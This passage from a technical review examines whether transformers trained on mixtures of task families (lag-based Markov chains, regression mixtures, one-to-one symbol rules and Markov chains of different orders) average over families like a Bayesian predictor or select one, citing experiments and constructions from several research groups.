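| 40 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

With a fixed β, the same network is close to hard selection early in the sequence, but later it spreads its weight across the lags more evenly than a Bayesian predictor would. This does little harm in practice because long sequences are rarely this evenly balanced. If the true lag is 1, the lead of lag 1 grows by about 0.12 matches per symbol, which keeps the construction's log-odds near 7 and its weight on the correct lag above 0.99.

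The method finds the right lag on long sequences only if the true lag has the highest expected share. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that no other lag has a higher expected share if there are two candidate lags, or if the symbols at the candidate lags are independent of one another. They checked the general case numerically but did not prove it. When the true lag has the highest expected share, the construction with a large β agrees with maximum likelihood as sequences grow longer, so it picks the lag that makes the sequence most probable.

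They then trained three-layer transformers on sequences of 128 symbols from an alphabet of five. Both ordinary and disentangled networks performed as well as the construction and matched maximum likelihood for lags 1 to 3, for lags 1 to 5, and for the set 1, 3 and 4. Two-layer networks failed with every number of heads the group tried, and more than three layers brought no improvement.

The trained networks also resembled the construction internally. With lags of 3, 5 and 7, the attention patterns in the first and third layers were almost identical to those in the construction, and the first-layer scores were proportional to the logarithms of P. The second layer had a similar diagonal pattern but differed in detail. With only one head in that layer, trained networks did better than the one-head construction. They evidently combined the shares more efficiently, in a way that D'Angelo and colleagues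 could not interpret.

The trained networks had large values of β, and their third layer put nearly all its attention on one symbol. This places them near the hard-selection end of the sharpness scale, although a sharpness of 1 would give a lower training loss. This may be because the same β has to be used for every sequence length. In the two-symbol example, a β of 100 matches the posterior only at about 43 scored symbols and is too sharp before that. Networks trained on just two lags (1 and 3) were an exception, performing closer to Bayesian averaging than to maximum likelihood on short sequences. The same architecture can therefore reach different points on the scale, depending on the task mixture.

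### One step of mirror descent

In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion draw a new lag for every symbol, choosing lag g with probability λ_g. Each sequence has its own proportions λ_1, …, λ_m. Even when these are known exactly, the prediction for the next symbol is a mixture of m rows of the transition table. The task to infer is the whole list of proportions, and all possible lists are equally likely before any symbols are observed.

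The ideal prediction uses the posterior mean of each λ_g, which has no simple formula. Mirror descent offers an approximation. It is a relative of gradient descent for quantities that must stay positive and sum to one: it multiplies each λ_g by the exponential of η times the gradient and then rescales. Starting from equal proportions, one step on the log-likelihood gives

λ_g ∝ exp(η m Σ_i q_i(g))

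The q_i(g) are the same shares as before. Here, q_i(g) is the probability that lag g produced symbol i if all lags are equally common.

A three-layer transformer can compute this estimate exactly. The first layer calculates the shares, the second averages them, and the third applies the softmax with a factor β and mixes the symbols at the different lags. One head per layer is enough, because the position encoding in this version gives each lag its own storage slot. The resulting formula is the same as the selective induction head's. The network estimates proportions when β is moderate and picks one lag when β is very large.

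D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that with step size η = 1/(m + 1), the one-step estimate agrees with the posterior mean to first order, so the two are nearly equal when the evidence is weak. For example, with two lags and a single scored symbol with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the posterior mean of λ_1 is 0.600 and one step gives 0.599. After ten such symbols, the posterior mean is 0.889, but one step with the same η gives 0.982. Longer sequences need a smaller step, and a stability analysis in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* suggests that the step size should be inversely proportional to the length. Averaging the shares in the second layer has this effect.

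The weights in the third layer are estimates of proportions in the data, not posterior probabilities of tasks, so a weight of 0.6 on lag 1 may only mean that lag 1 produces 60% of the symbols. The sharpness scale would therefore apply to the posterior over all possible lists of proportions. At a sharpness of 1, the predictor uses the posterior mean, and at infinite sharpness it uses the single most probable list, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the example, that estimate is λ_1 = 1 after one symbol and after ten. The one-step estimate is almost exactly at the averaging end of the scale after one symbol and has moved well towards selection after ten.

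Trained networks followed the construction closely. Three-layer transformers, both disentangled and ordinary, had about the same error at each sequence length as the one-step formula with a tuned step size. Their error was close to the Bayesian predictor's on short sequences but higher on longer ones. Their attention patterns had the same diagonal structure as in the construction, and the first layer had learned the transition table. D'Angelo and Flammarion computed the loss only on the last symbol of each sequence, which helped make the comparison clean because the network could learn a value of β for one length instead of a compromise across lengths. They also used squared error instead of the usual log loss, because a softmax output does not fit the mixture that the construction computes.

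More steps of mirror descent bring the estimate closer to the posterior mean at first, but running it to convergence makes the estimate worse again because it ends at the maximum-likelihood answer. Five-layer transformers were about as accurate as two steps, though on long sequences the results varied between training runs and some networks did better. D'Angelo and Flammarion do not claim that these networks carry out two steps, and they left an explicit construction for several steps to future work.

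## Experiments on mixtures of regression and classification tasks

In 2023 several groups trained transformers on mixtures of task families and compared them with specialists, networks trained on only one family. They were the first to show that ordinary training on a mixture produces a network that handles each family about as well as a specialist. Researchers later added more detailed Bayesian baselines and looked more closely at prompts from outside the mixture.

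### Two noise levels, or two kinds of label

Bai and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on two mixtures of problems with 20 inputs. The first combined linear regressions with different amounts of noise. The second combined noiseless linear regression with linear classification, where the label is the sign of a weighted sum. They scaled the random weights so that the weighted sums had a variance of about 1.

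The experiments used two architectures. The first, which came from the paper's theory, was trained on a mixture of noise levels 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and tested on 0.1 and 0.5. The second, a standard GPT-2 design, was trained on a mixture of only 0.1 and 0.5 and tested on the same two levels.

The GPT-2 network came close to the best possible error on both noise levels, at every prompt length up to 40 examples. With this scaling, the best ridge penalties are 0.2 for the lower noise and 5 for the higher. After 20 examples, the network did better across the two tasks than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. A network trained on only one noise level was nearly optimal at that level but clearly worse at the other. On the second mixture, the network matched least squares on regression prompts and logistic regression on classification prompts, while networks trained on only one of these tasks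 did poorly on the other. The architecture from the theory gave similar results.

Neither experiment shows whether the network averages or selects. In the second mixture, the first label already identifies the family, as it does for the label test in the group's construction. The noise level stays uncertain for longer, but while it does, averaging and selecting have almost the same error. Ten examples leave half of the 20-dimensional weight vector undetermined, which alone contributes an error of 0.5. The log-odds in favour of the true noise level then average only about 0.4 to 0.6, so the prompt is ambiguous, but the two ridge predictions are so similar that choosing one instead of averaging them would add at most about 0.02 to the error. After 20 examples the choice of penalty matters much more, but by then the average log-odds are about 3 when the true noise is 0.1, which corresponds to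 a posterior probability of 95%.

### What it costs not to know the family

A specialist network, trained on only one function family, doesn't have to work out which family is active, so selection error can be measured as the extra error of a network trained on the mixture. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, measured this extra error for a mixture of dense linear functions, with 20 non-zero weights, and sparse ones, with only 2. They trained a network with 9.5 million parameters on about a billion noiseless sequences.

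The network was tested after 16 examples, which are too few to determine 20 weights. When the two task families were equally common in training, it was about as accurate on each as the corresponding specialist. This was also true at other prompt lengths and mixing proportions, as long as neither family was too rare. Small differences on short prompts shrank quickly as examples were added. Results were the same for a mixture of dense linear functions and small ReLU networks.

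Smaller networks performed worse on some families but not all. In the dense-and-sparse mixture, the networks with 0.2 and 1.2 million parameters were both much worse than the largest one on sparse prompts, but only the smallest was worse on dense prompts. Network size made no difference on prompts from the ReLU family.

In a workshop paper, *Can Transformers In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?*, the same three researchers (Tripuraneni, Doshi and Yadlowsky, 2023) also found that having to select the task family added almost no error for balanced mixtures. When they trained networks with an instruction that named the task family, they found that this could reduce any error that selection still added.

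Either method would lose almost no accuracy here, because the dense-and-sparse mixture is hardly ever ambiguous. For each of the 190 ways to choose 2 inputs out of 20, two noiseless examples determine the two weights, and a third either fits them exactly or does not. An ideal predictor can therefore identify the family with certainty after three examples. A trained network may need more, but its accuracy after 16 examples shows only that the right procedure dominates by then.

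#### Rare families

Tripuraneni and colleagues found non-monotonic learning curves for task families that were rare in training, with the error sometimes rising as examples were added. The shape of the curve depended on the task.

This can happen even with ideal Bayesian prediction. Wakayama and Suzuki point out that the ideal predictor's uncertainty can only shrink, on average, as examples arrive, but that average is over the whole mixture, so the error on one rare family can still rise. With no examples, the best prediction is usually near zero. After a few examples, the predictor may fit a function from a common family because it doesn't yet have enough evidence to overcome the rare family's prior probability of 1%. That ill-fitting function can produce a larger error than predicting zero.

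In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 networks on linear regression alone or on quadratic regression alone, both with 20 inputs, and tested them on other kinds of function. The error peaked at exactly 20 examples. Least squares has the same peak, because with 20 examples and 20 weights it fits every example exactly, even if that requires extreme weights.

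#### Other training schemes and architectures

Training on several families can also reduce the amount of training data needed. In *How does Multi-Task Training Affect Transformer In-Context Capabilities?* (2024), networks trained with a curriculum, a planned order of tasks, performed about as well as specialists while using a ninth as much training data. They also reached the optimal error on some function classes where no specialist converged.

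*Can Mamba In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?* tests Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state along the sequence instead of using attention. Mamba matched both the single-task baselines and the transformers, so the ability is not specific to transformers. Good accuracy on a mixture is therefore weak evidence that a model uses any particular attention-based mechanism, including those in the constructions.

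### Comparison with the exact Bayesian average

A stricter test compares the network with the exact Bayesian average while the family is still uncertain. Panwar and colleagues ran this test at about the same time as Bai and colleagues, on the mixture in which the first weight is either 3 or −3. The functions had ten inputs and no noise, and their other nine weights were drawn from a standard normal distribution. The 12-layer network trained for 500,000 steps.

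They found that the network's outputs match the Bayesian average at every prompt length. This is informative because hard selection would have a higher error in this mixture, especially on short prompts. Before the first example, the Bayesian average predicts zero for every input and has an expected squared error of 18, while hard selection has to guess the sign of the first weight and has an expected squared error of 27. The difference falls to about 3 after one example and below 1 after three. The match on the shortest prompts is therefore evidence against hard selection, at least as a description of the network's outputs.

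The plots also include a predictor that always assumes the wrong family. Its error grows with the number of examples because it distorts the other nine weights to make up for the first. The errors of the network, the Bayesian average and the right-family predictor all reach zero after ten examples.

Panwar and colleagues also trained on many other mixtures, including sparse regression, regression with weights of only +1 or −1, decision trees and small neural networks. On these mixtures, their network matched the specialists. This extends the 2023 findings to more families, but matching specialists is the weaker kind of evidence.

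*Transformers Can Optimally Learn Regression Mixture Models* uses a mixture with a finite set of weight vectors, for which the memorising predictor is optimal. Transformers also reached low error on this problem.

#### A baseline that knows the family

Wakayama and Suzuki compared their network with two ideal predictors. One is the Bayesian average over families, and the other is given the true family and only has to infer the task within it. The difference between the two predictors' errors is the extra error from not knowing the family, which no network can avoid.

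The first experiment mixed two families of functions with five inputs each. Functions in the first family were linear, while those in the second applied tanh to each input before taking the weighted sum. The weights were centred on 3 in the first family and on −3 in the second. After training on 12.8 million prompts, a GPT-2 network had almost exactly the same error curve as the Bayesian average. Both matched the error of the known-family predictor after three or four examples.

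The second experiment added a third family, in which each input x becomes x|x|, and varied the noise. These are the mean squared errors at the lowest and highest noise levels:

| Noise | Examples | Transformer | Bayesian average | Known family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 23.94 | 22.43 | 6.12 |
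| 0.5 | 3 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

After one example with low noise, uncertainty about the family accounts for 14 of the 18 units of error. The transformer's error is only 1.1 higher than that of the Bayesian average.

Wakayama and Suzuki did not report a hard-selection baseline, so it isn't clear how much worse selecting one family would have been than averaging. The difference depends on how the posterior is spread. If only two families are plausible and the odds are 4 to 1, selecting adds a quarter of the penalty for not knowing the family. Here that would be 3.5, about three times the transformer's excess. At more lopsided odds, selecting would add less. The results favour averaging, but the remaining 1.1 could come from a sharpness somewhat different from 1 as well as from imperfect training.

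At the lower noise level, an experimenter could test averaging against selection even after five examples by picking out the few prompts that remain ambiguous. The average posterior probability of the wrong families is only 0.1% at that point, but the Bayesian average still has eight times the error of the known-family predictor. The ambiguous prompts probably account for most of the difference, because the families make very different predictions. At the higher noise level, the two ideal predictors have nearly the same error after five examples, even though the average probability of the wrong families is five times higher.

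### Prompts that fit none of the families

So far, every prompt came from one of the families in the mixture. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested the dense-and-sparse network on functions with between 2 and 20 non-zero weights. After 16 examples, its predictions nearly matched the sparse specialist's on very sparse functions and the dense specialist's on dense ones. At around four non-zero weights, it agreed with neither specialist. The researchers concluded that the network's predictions were somewhere between the two, and that it was not simply choosing one family.

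An exact Bayesian average would not produce this result, although it looks like averaging. No function with two non-zero weights can pass through 16 noiseless points from a function with four, so the sparse family has a posterior probability of zero, and both averaging and selecting would give the dense answer. The network may treat small misfits as noise, which would leave the sparse family with some weight. It may instead have learned a general preference for sparse weight vectors, without combining two predictions. The distances to the two specialists can't distinguish these explanations, because a prediction can be far from both without lying between them.

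#### Sums of trained functions

Even if a network can blend families, it may fail on a function that is itself a blend. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of straight lines and cosine waves with a single input, and it predicted well on each family. When given examples from weighted sums of a line and a wave, it made reasonable predictions if one component dominated. If both mattered, its predictions were erratic and had little to do with the examples. A network trained only on lines did better in one respect, since it roughly found the line of best fit.

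This failure is not evidence against averaging. A Bayesian average fits a line to all the data, fits a wave to all the data, and then mixes the two predictions. To fit a sum, a predictor must estimate both components together, which the training mixture did not require. The network should therefore fail on sums whether it averages or selects.

The group also tested waves with unusual frequencies. Most training waves had a frequency near 1, and only about 100 in a billion sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled moderately rare frequencies but failed as they became more extreme.

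Other networks can combine functions that they saw only separately in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model trained on prompts that each used a multiple of one of three fixed cosine waves. The model's error was negligible on sums of all three waves. When the training prompts used only the first wave, the error rose as the test functions moved away from it.

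The outcomes probably differ because the problems need different kinds of estimation. With three fixed waves, one linear regression on three coefficients handles both single waves and sums. No such shared procedure is available for lines and waves of any frequency. The success on sums also clearly departs from the Bayesian predictor for the training mixture, which gives sums a probability of zero.

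Transformers can also depart from Bayesian prediction when all the training tasks come from a single family. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the training tasks are linear functions whose weight vectors lie within a certain angle of a fixed direction, with 180 degrees covering every direction. Networks trained on a narrow range did badly outside it, but those trained with an angle of about 120 degrees or more performed well in all directions, including those absent from training. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior would rule out those directions. Panwar and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on sufficiently diverse tasks can handle new ones, though some generalised broadly early in training and later lost the ability.

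Theory so far covers milder shifts. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) analyses mixtures of easier and harder tasks, where the test distribution may differ from that of a training family by a limited amount. It measures the difference by the χ² divergence, which is infinite if the test distribution includes tasks that the family excludes. The analysis therefore allows tasks to be more frequent in testing than in training, but doesn't cover tasks that are impossible under the training distribution, such as the sums of lines and waves.

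#### Which procedure wins when none fits

Wang and colleagues tested how networks respond to prompts from function families absent from their training. They first trained separate GPT-2 networks on linear regression, quadratic regression and small ReLU networks. On unfamiliar functions, each one performed much like an ordinary model from its own training family, fitted to the prompt's examples by gradient descent. For instance, the network trained on linear regression behaved like a fitted linear model even when the data were quadratic.

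Wang and colleagues then trained one network on all three families and tested it on four new kinds of function: square roots, cubics, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and networks with sigmoid units. On each, it did about as well as the best of the three networks trained on a single family. They concluded that a transformer selects the learned procedure with the lowest error on the prompt, even if none of them is right for the function.

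The experiment doesn't quite show that the network chooses among its procedures, because the ReLU specialist performed best on all four kinds of function. A network that used its ReLU procedure whenever the data were neither linear nor quadratic would have given the same results. A harder test would include unfamiliar functions on which the linear or quadratic specialist performs best. The results on sums of linear and quadratic functions do fit the earlier pattern, since the network had trained on both parts and still only matched the best specialist.

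Wang and colleagues also have a theoretical explanation, which builds on earlier work by Lin and Lee. Suppose that the training tasks are linear regressions in several clusters, each with its own typical inputs and typical weights. The ideal prediction is a weighted average over the clusters. For two clusters a and b, the ratio of their weights after the prompt is

(ratio before the prompt) × exp(Ψ_input + Ψ_error)

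Ψ_input is positive when the prompt's inputs are closer to those of cluster a. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, Ψ_error is positive or zero when cluster a's typical weights have the lower error on the prompt's examples. A cluster can therefore gain weight without being correct.

In this theory, what they call selection is a shift in the weights of a Bayesian average. The shift can remain incomplete because Ψ_input approaches a fixed value as the prompt grows, instead of increasing without limit. This happens because each cluster spreads widely enough to allow any average input. An incomplete shift does little harm, since every cluster's estimate of the regression weights approaches the same answer when there is enough data. The numerical check of the theory used the formula for the ideal predictor, so it did not test whether a trained network follows the same rule.

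The group also tested a pretrained language model on this kind of ambiguity. They wrote sentences that could be classified by sentiment, type or location, and replaced the labels with meaningless strings, so only the examples showed which criterion applied. As the number of examples grew, accuracy under the correct criterion again became much higher than under the other two. The reported accuracies count an answer as correct if it is among the model's top five, so they don't show how the model divides its probability when the criterion is still unclear.

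A second language task had the opposite outcome. The examples paired each word with a related word spelled backwards, such as its antonym or French translation. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, reversed the original word more often than it reversed the related word. Reversing the original word contradicts the examples, but it is probably the more common task in training text. A Bayesian predictor with a strong enough prior would make the same mistake on a short prompt, and so would a model that can't find the related word and then reverse it.

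## Experiments on rule tasks with exactly known posteriors

In the regression mixtures, a small gap between a network's predictions and the Bayesian average could come from imperfect training or from a sharpness somewhat different from 1. These explanations are easier to tell apart in tasks with rules on a small set of symbols, because an experimenter can find the posterior by counting. Each example eliminates every rule inconsistent with it and leaves the remaining rules in a family equally probable. The counts therefore give the exact Bayesian probability of every possible answer after each example in each prompt.

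Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, first used this method on a single family. Each sequence followed a new one-to-one rule on 20 symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such rules, far too many to memorise. After k examples, the 20 − k unused outputs are equally likely, so the ideal prediction has an entropy of log₂(20 − k) bits. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of this entropy on average.

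Two distributions can have the same entropy but favor different symbols, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. On inputs that had not yet appeared in the sequence, the network placed about 2.7% of its probability on different symbols than the Bayesian predictor did. The match looks slightly better when measured by entropy error, because entropy barely changes when a nearly even distribution becomes a little uneven.

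### Rotations against arbitrary rules

Dalal and colleagues made the family uncertain as well, using the equal mixture of rotations and arbitrary one-to-one rules on 16 symbols. Suppose the first k examples all show the same shift. Their outputs have probability 1/16 under the rotations and (16 − k)!/16! under the arbitrary rules. The ratio of these two numbers, called the Bayes factor, is

15!/(16 − k)! = 15 × 14 × … × (17 − k)

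With equal priors, the Bayes factor is also the posterior odds in favour of a rotation:

| Matching examples | Bayes factor | Posterior for rotations | Probability of the rotation's next symbol | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 210 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2,730 | 0.9996 | 0.9997 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 32,760 | 0.99997 | 0.99997 | 0.0006 |

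The network outputs probabilities for symbols, not for families, but an experimenter can work backwards. If the network gives the rotation's symbol a probability of q, the implied posterior for the rotations is

(q − 1/(16 − k)) / (1 − 1/(16 − k))

For instance, an output of 0.942 after two examples implies a posterior of 0.938. The formula assumes that the output is a mixture of the two families' predictions, and it returns a number whether or not the network computes such a mixture.

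Dalal and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 2.8 million parameters on this mixture. Its average entropy error was 0.12 bits, and its implied posterior was off by 0.04 on average. Larger networks did much better. To interpret these errors, it helps to calculate what some simple predictors would score over the 15 predictions in a sequence, with both families equally common:

| Predictor | Average entropy error (bits) |
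|---|---|
| Ignores rotations | 1.28 |
| Hard selection | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Sharpness of 2 | 0.02 |
| Trained network, 2.8 million parameters | 0.12 |
| Trained network, 25 million parameters | 0.008 |
| Trained network, 152 million parameters | 0.005 |

The range for hard selection depends on which family it picks after one example, when the two are tied. Hard selection would also give an average error of about 0.04 in the implied posterior. The smallest network's two averages are therefore consistent with hard selection, although Dalal and colleagues report that its implied posterior followed the Bayesian one at every position. The larger networks' results rule out hard selection for this task, because their errors are at least ten times smaller than hard selection would give. Their errors are also smaller than those of a predictor with a sharpness of 2.

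### Involutions and 3-cycles

An involution swaps symbols in pairs, so if 3 goes to 8, then 8 goes to 3. Dalal and colleagues used involutions that send no symbol to itself, and again mixed them equally with arbitrary one-to-one rules. There are 2,027,025 such involutions on 16 symbols.

Most examples give little evidence about which family is active. After two examples with unrelated symbols, the odds in favour of an involution are only 1.23 to 1, a probability of 55%. The informative examples use an earlier output as the new input. An involution must map it back to the earlier input, while an arbitrary rule can map it to any of 14 unused outputs. If the third example maps back in this way, it multiplies the odds by 14 and raises the probability to 95%. Dalal and colleagues placed one such test after every two new inputs, in both training and evaluation.

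With integers as symbols, the network's entropy error was 0.011 bits and its implied posterior was off by 0.004. These small errors again rule out hard selection. Just before the first return test, the Bayesian prediction has an entropy of 2.5 bits, while a predictor that had already settled on involutions would have an entropy of zero. The difference at that position alone would add roughly 0.15 bits to the average error, far more than the 0.011 bits measured.

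In both of these mixtures, one family contains the other, so a network could do fairly well by assuming the smaller family until an example contradicts it. To remove this shortcut, Dalal and colleagues mixed involutions with 3-cycle rules, which send a to b, b to c and c back to a. No rule belongs to both families. The experiment used 12 symbols, which allow 10,395 involutions and 246,400 3-cycle rules.

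A single return test now distinguishes involutions from 3-cycles, because an involution always returns to the starting symbol and a 3-cycle never does. The probability that the network gives to the starting symbol is therefore directly its implied posterior for involutions. This probability differed from the exact posterior by less than 0.001 on average.

This result depends on the brief period when the network could not tell the families apart. After two examples with four different symbols, the odds are 10 to 9 in favour of an involution, and after the first return test they are zero or infinite. A hard selector would be wrong by nearly 0.5 at that test and correct afterwards. Its average error over all positions would still be far more than 0.001, so the network divided its probability between the families during that period.

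The entropy error was larger here, at 0.077 bits. Because the implied posterior was so accurate, most of this error probably came from predictions within each family, such as which third symbol completes a cycle. The return tests came at predictable positions, so the network could have relied on position. Dalal and colleagues suggest randomising the order of the tests to check for this.

### Symbols that change their meaning

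An ideal Bayesian predictor would perform equally well whatever the symbols were called, provided it knew their order. Dalal and colleagues tested this by relabelling the 16 symbols at random in every sequence. Each sequence began with a header giving the new order, so a predictor that used it could still recognise a rotation.

The network did not learn to use rotations. Its entropy error was 1.28 bits, the same as for a predictor that ignores them. It had learned only that a one-to-one rule never repeats an output. With 64 symbols the error was 2.30 bits, again about the same as for a predictor that ignores rotations.

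Larger networks and longer training made little difference to the error. Networks with 25, 152 and 316 million parameters had errors of 1.20, 1.19 and 1.17 bits. Another network with 25 million parameters stayed at 1.28 bits throughout 500,000 training steps, so the slight decline may not be due to size.

For involutions, by contrast, relabelling the symbols in every sequence did not hurt performance, even without a header. The entropy error was 0.009 bits, no worse than with integers, and the involution against 3-cycle results were unchanged. Recognising an involution only requires finding the current input among the earlier outputs and retrieving the symbol that produced it. Attention is good at this kind of matching, which does not depend on any order among the symbols. Dalal and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation but did not look for an attention head that does the matching.

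#### Reading the header and using it

Dalal and colleagues then tried to find out which step of the rotation task fails. To solve a relabelled rotation, a network must convert each symbol to its place in the order, work out the shift, apply it to the new input, and convert the result back to a symbol.

A network trained only to convert symbols to integers reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps, so reading the header was not the obstacle. Another network had to use the header to shift a symbol and name the result. After 150,000 steps it was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In the full task, the network did not use the header. It attended to the header no more than uniform attention would, and its error was unchanged when the header was false or missing.

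Learning to add integers in the rotation task did not help a network when the integers were relabelled with other symbols. Its error on the relabelled task was 1.42 bits.

One control used arbitrary labels that stayed the same in every sequence, and the error fell to 0.009 bits, averaged over three training runs. This shows that the difficulty comes from the labels changing between sequences rather than from their not being numbers. Integer tokens are also a fixed set of arbitrary labels, because the vectors that represent them normally start out random. The gap between 0.009 bits in this control and 0.12 bits in the first integer experiment therefore probably reflects differences in how training went. A longer integer run supports this, because a network with 25 million parameters still had an error of 0.097 bits after 436,000 steps, although another of the same size had reached 0.008 bits.

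The network had an error of 0.03 bits on multiplication by a constant modulo 17 with fixed symbols, and 1.17 bits with changing ones. On rules of the form ax + b modulo 17, it failed even with fixed symbols, with an error of 1.11 bits, and a network nine times larger did no better. Identifying one of these rules takes two examples and a modular division. Dalal and colleagues did not try the longer training or the gradual change in the task mixture that had helped with rotations, so the failure may not be permanent.

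Despite the relabelling result, transformers can sometimes do arithmetic with symbols whose meaning changes. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on products in small groups, which include addition modulo 3 to 10. They reassigned the symbols in every sequence and gave no header, only up to 200 worked products. The network answered almost perfectly, even when neither the product in question nor its reversed form appeared in the prompt. It also did well on eight-element groups that were absent from its training.

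The network managed this mostly without the kind of arithmetic that a fixed labelling allows. Besides copying known answers, it recognised the symbol that acts as zero and ruled out answers that other products had already used. Its accuracy was only about 60% when it had to chain several products. This fits the diagnosis by Dalal and colleagues, since the network did well where it could match symbols and worse where it had to combine several steps. The long prompts also gave it ways to find the answer that a rotation prompt does not.

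### One contradicting example

After five examples with the same shift, a single example with a different shift lowers the posterior probability of a rotation from 0.99997 to zero. The ideal prediction for the next input then becomes uniform over the ten unused outputs, and its entropy rises from almost zero to 3.3 bits.

Dalal and colleagues found that the network trained on integers makes this jump in a single step and keeps no preference for the rotation. An arbitrary rule matches a rotation on its first five examples about once in 33,000 sequences, so the network would have seen on the order of a hundred such prompts in training.

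The collapse is consistent with both averaging over families and selecting one, because either would drop an impossible family immediately. It rules out a network that averages its evidence over the examples, like the selective induction head that D'Angelo and colleagues constructed, because five examples that fit a family would still outweigh one that contradicts it.

Bayesian prediction does not always produce sudden reversals, either. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on pairs of Markov chains whose transition matrices never changed within a sequence. In a test, they replaced both matrices after 256 tokens. Because no single token proves the change, a Bayesian predictor that assumes a constant source keeps blending old and new data. After another 768 tokens, the transformer's loss was still 0.350 bits per prediction higher than it would have been without the change, compared with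 0.345 in the Bayesian calculation.

### When the simpler chain wins

Smaller families also have an advantage when their parameters are continuous and their members cannot be counted. *In-Context Occam's Razor* analyzes this case for Markov chains of different orders.

With V symbols, a chain of order s has Vˢ contexts, and each context has V − 1 free probabilities. This gives d = Vˢ(V − 1) free parameters. The probability of a sequence under the family is an average over all the chains in it, and only chains close to the best-fitting one contribute much. A sequence of length T determines each parameter to within a range of about 1/√T. The share of chains that fit well therefore shrinks like T^(−d/2), and taking logarithms gives

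log P(sequence | order s) ≈ log P(sequence | best chain of order s) − (d/2) log T

The last term is the complexity penalty. For three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free parameters and an order-3 chain has 54, so the penalties differ by 24 log T.

If the source is of order 1, both families fit a long sequence about equally well, so the penalty determines which one the posterior favors. If the source is of order 3, the order-3 family's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the penalty, which grows only with log T. The posterior can still favor order 1 on a short sequence, before enough evidence for the longer history has accumulated.

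Trained transformers follow this pattern. *In-Context Occam's Razor* describes a six-layer network trained on equal numbers of order-1 and order-3 Markov chains, with sequences of 300 symbols. On new order-1 sequences, its predictions were closest to how often each symbol had followed the current one, and on order-3 sequences, to how often each symbol had followed the last three. A two-layer network made the same distinction between orders 1 and 2.

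These prompts, however, left little doubt about the right order. At 300 symbols the penalties differ by 137. The approximation overstates the resulting odds, because each of the 27 order-3 contexts occurs only about 11 times, but they are still overwhelming. The experiment therefore shows that the network finds the right order when the evidence is strong, but doesn't test how it behaves when the order is unclear.

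A regression version has the same limitation. In one family all 20 weights can be non-zero, and in the other only the first ten can. With 11 to 19 noiseless examples from the simpler family, the ten-weight and 20-weight least-squares solutions both fit perfectly but make different predictions. The network followed the ten-weight solution. An ideal predictor would be certain of this choice, because ten weights have no chance of exactly fitting 11 examples from a random 20-weight function.

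#### Where the preference comes from

The preference for simpler chains depends on the training mixture. A network trained only on order-3 chains kept using the last three symbols even on order-1 sequences. This is what Bayes' rule implies, since a random order-3 chain has zero probability of being exactly an order-1 chain.

A network can also make simple predictions because it has not learned the complex rule. When the network's internal vectors had only 30 components, it learned the order-1 frequencies but never the order-3 ones. If it had been tested only on order-1 prompts, it would have seemed to prefer the simpler explanation. Evidence for Occam's razor therefore requires showing that the network uses the simple rule when that is enough and the complex one otherwise.

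Results on orders missing from training are harder to interpret. The network trained on orders 1 and 3 treated order-4 sequences as order 3, but its predictions on order-2 sequences were about equally close to the order-2 and order-3 frequencies. An order-2 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain, so a Bayesian predictor that settled on order 3 would estimate nearly the same probabilities as one that settled on order 2. The order-2 result could therefore reflect either a compromise between learned procedures or the selection of order 3.

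### What matching outputs leave open

Even the rotation networks that best match the Bayesian average could contain a discrete switch. In this task, the ideal prediction depends only on how many examples have appeared and whether they all show the same shift. A network could record whether the shifts match in a yes-or-no variable, then use a short stored list to look up how much probability to give the rotation's symbol (0.533 after one example, 0.942 after two, 0.996 after three). This would reproduce the Bayesian average exactly without calculating a posterior.

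Networks with different architectures can also produce nearly the same outputs. On one-to-one rules with 20 symbols, Agarwal and colleagues compared a transformer with Mamba and with an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running memory along the sequence instead of using attention. The entropy error was 0.007 bits for the transformer, 0.010 for Mamba and 0.009 for the LSTM. They therefore limit their claim of Bayesian inference to the function from inputs to outputs.

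Tests outside the training distribution can rule out some explanations of how a transformer makes its predictions, but they leave more than one. Feder and Urbanke took their source with two independent chains, in which each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of states, and shuffled the symbols. This made the chains dependent, but a Bayesian predictor with the original training prior would still assume they were independent. After 1,024 tokens, its loss was 2.299 bits above that of a predictor that knew the source. The transformer's loss was 2.309 bits above, so it made almost the same mistake. However, any method that estimated the two chains separately would have a similar loss, whether or not it used a posterior. Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

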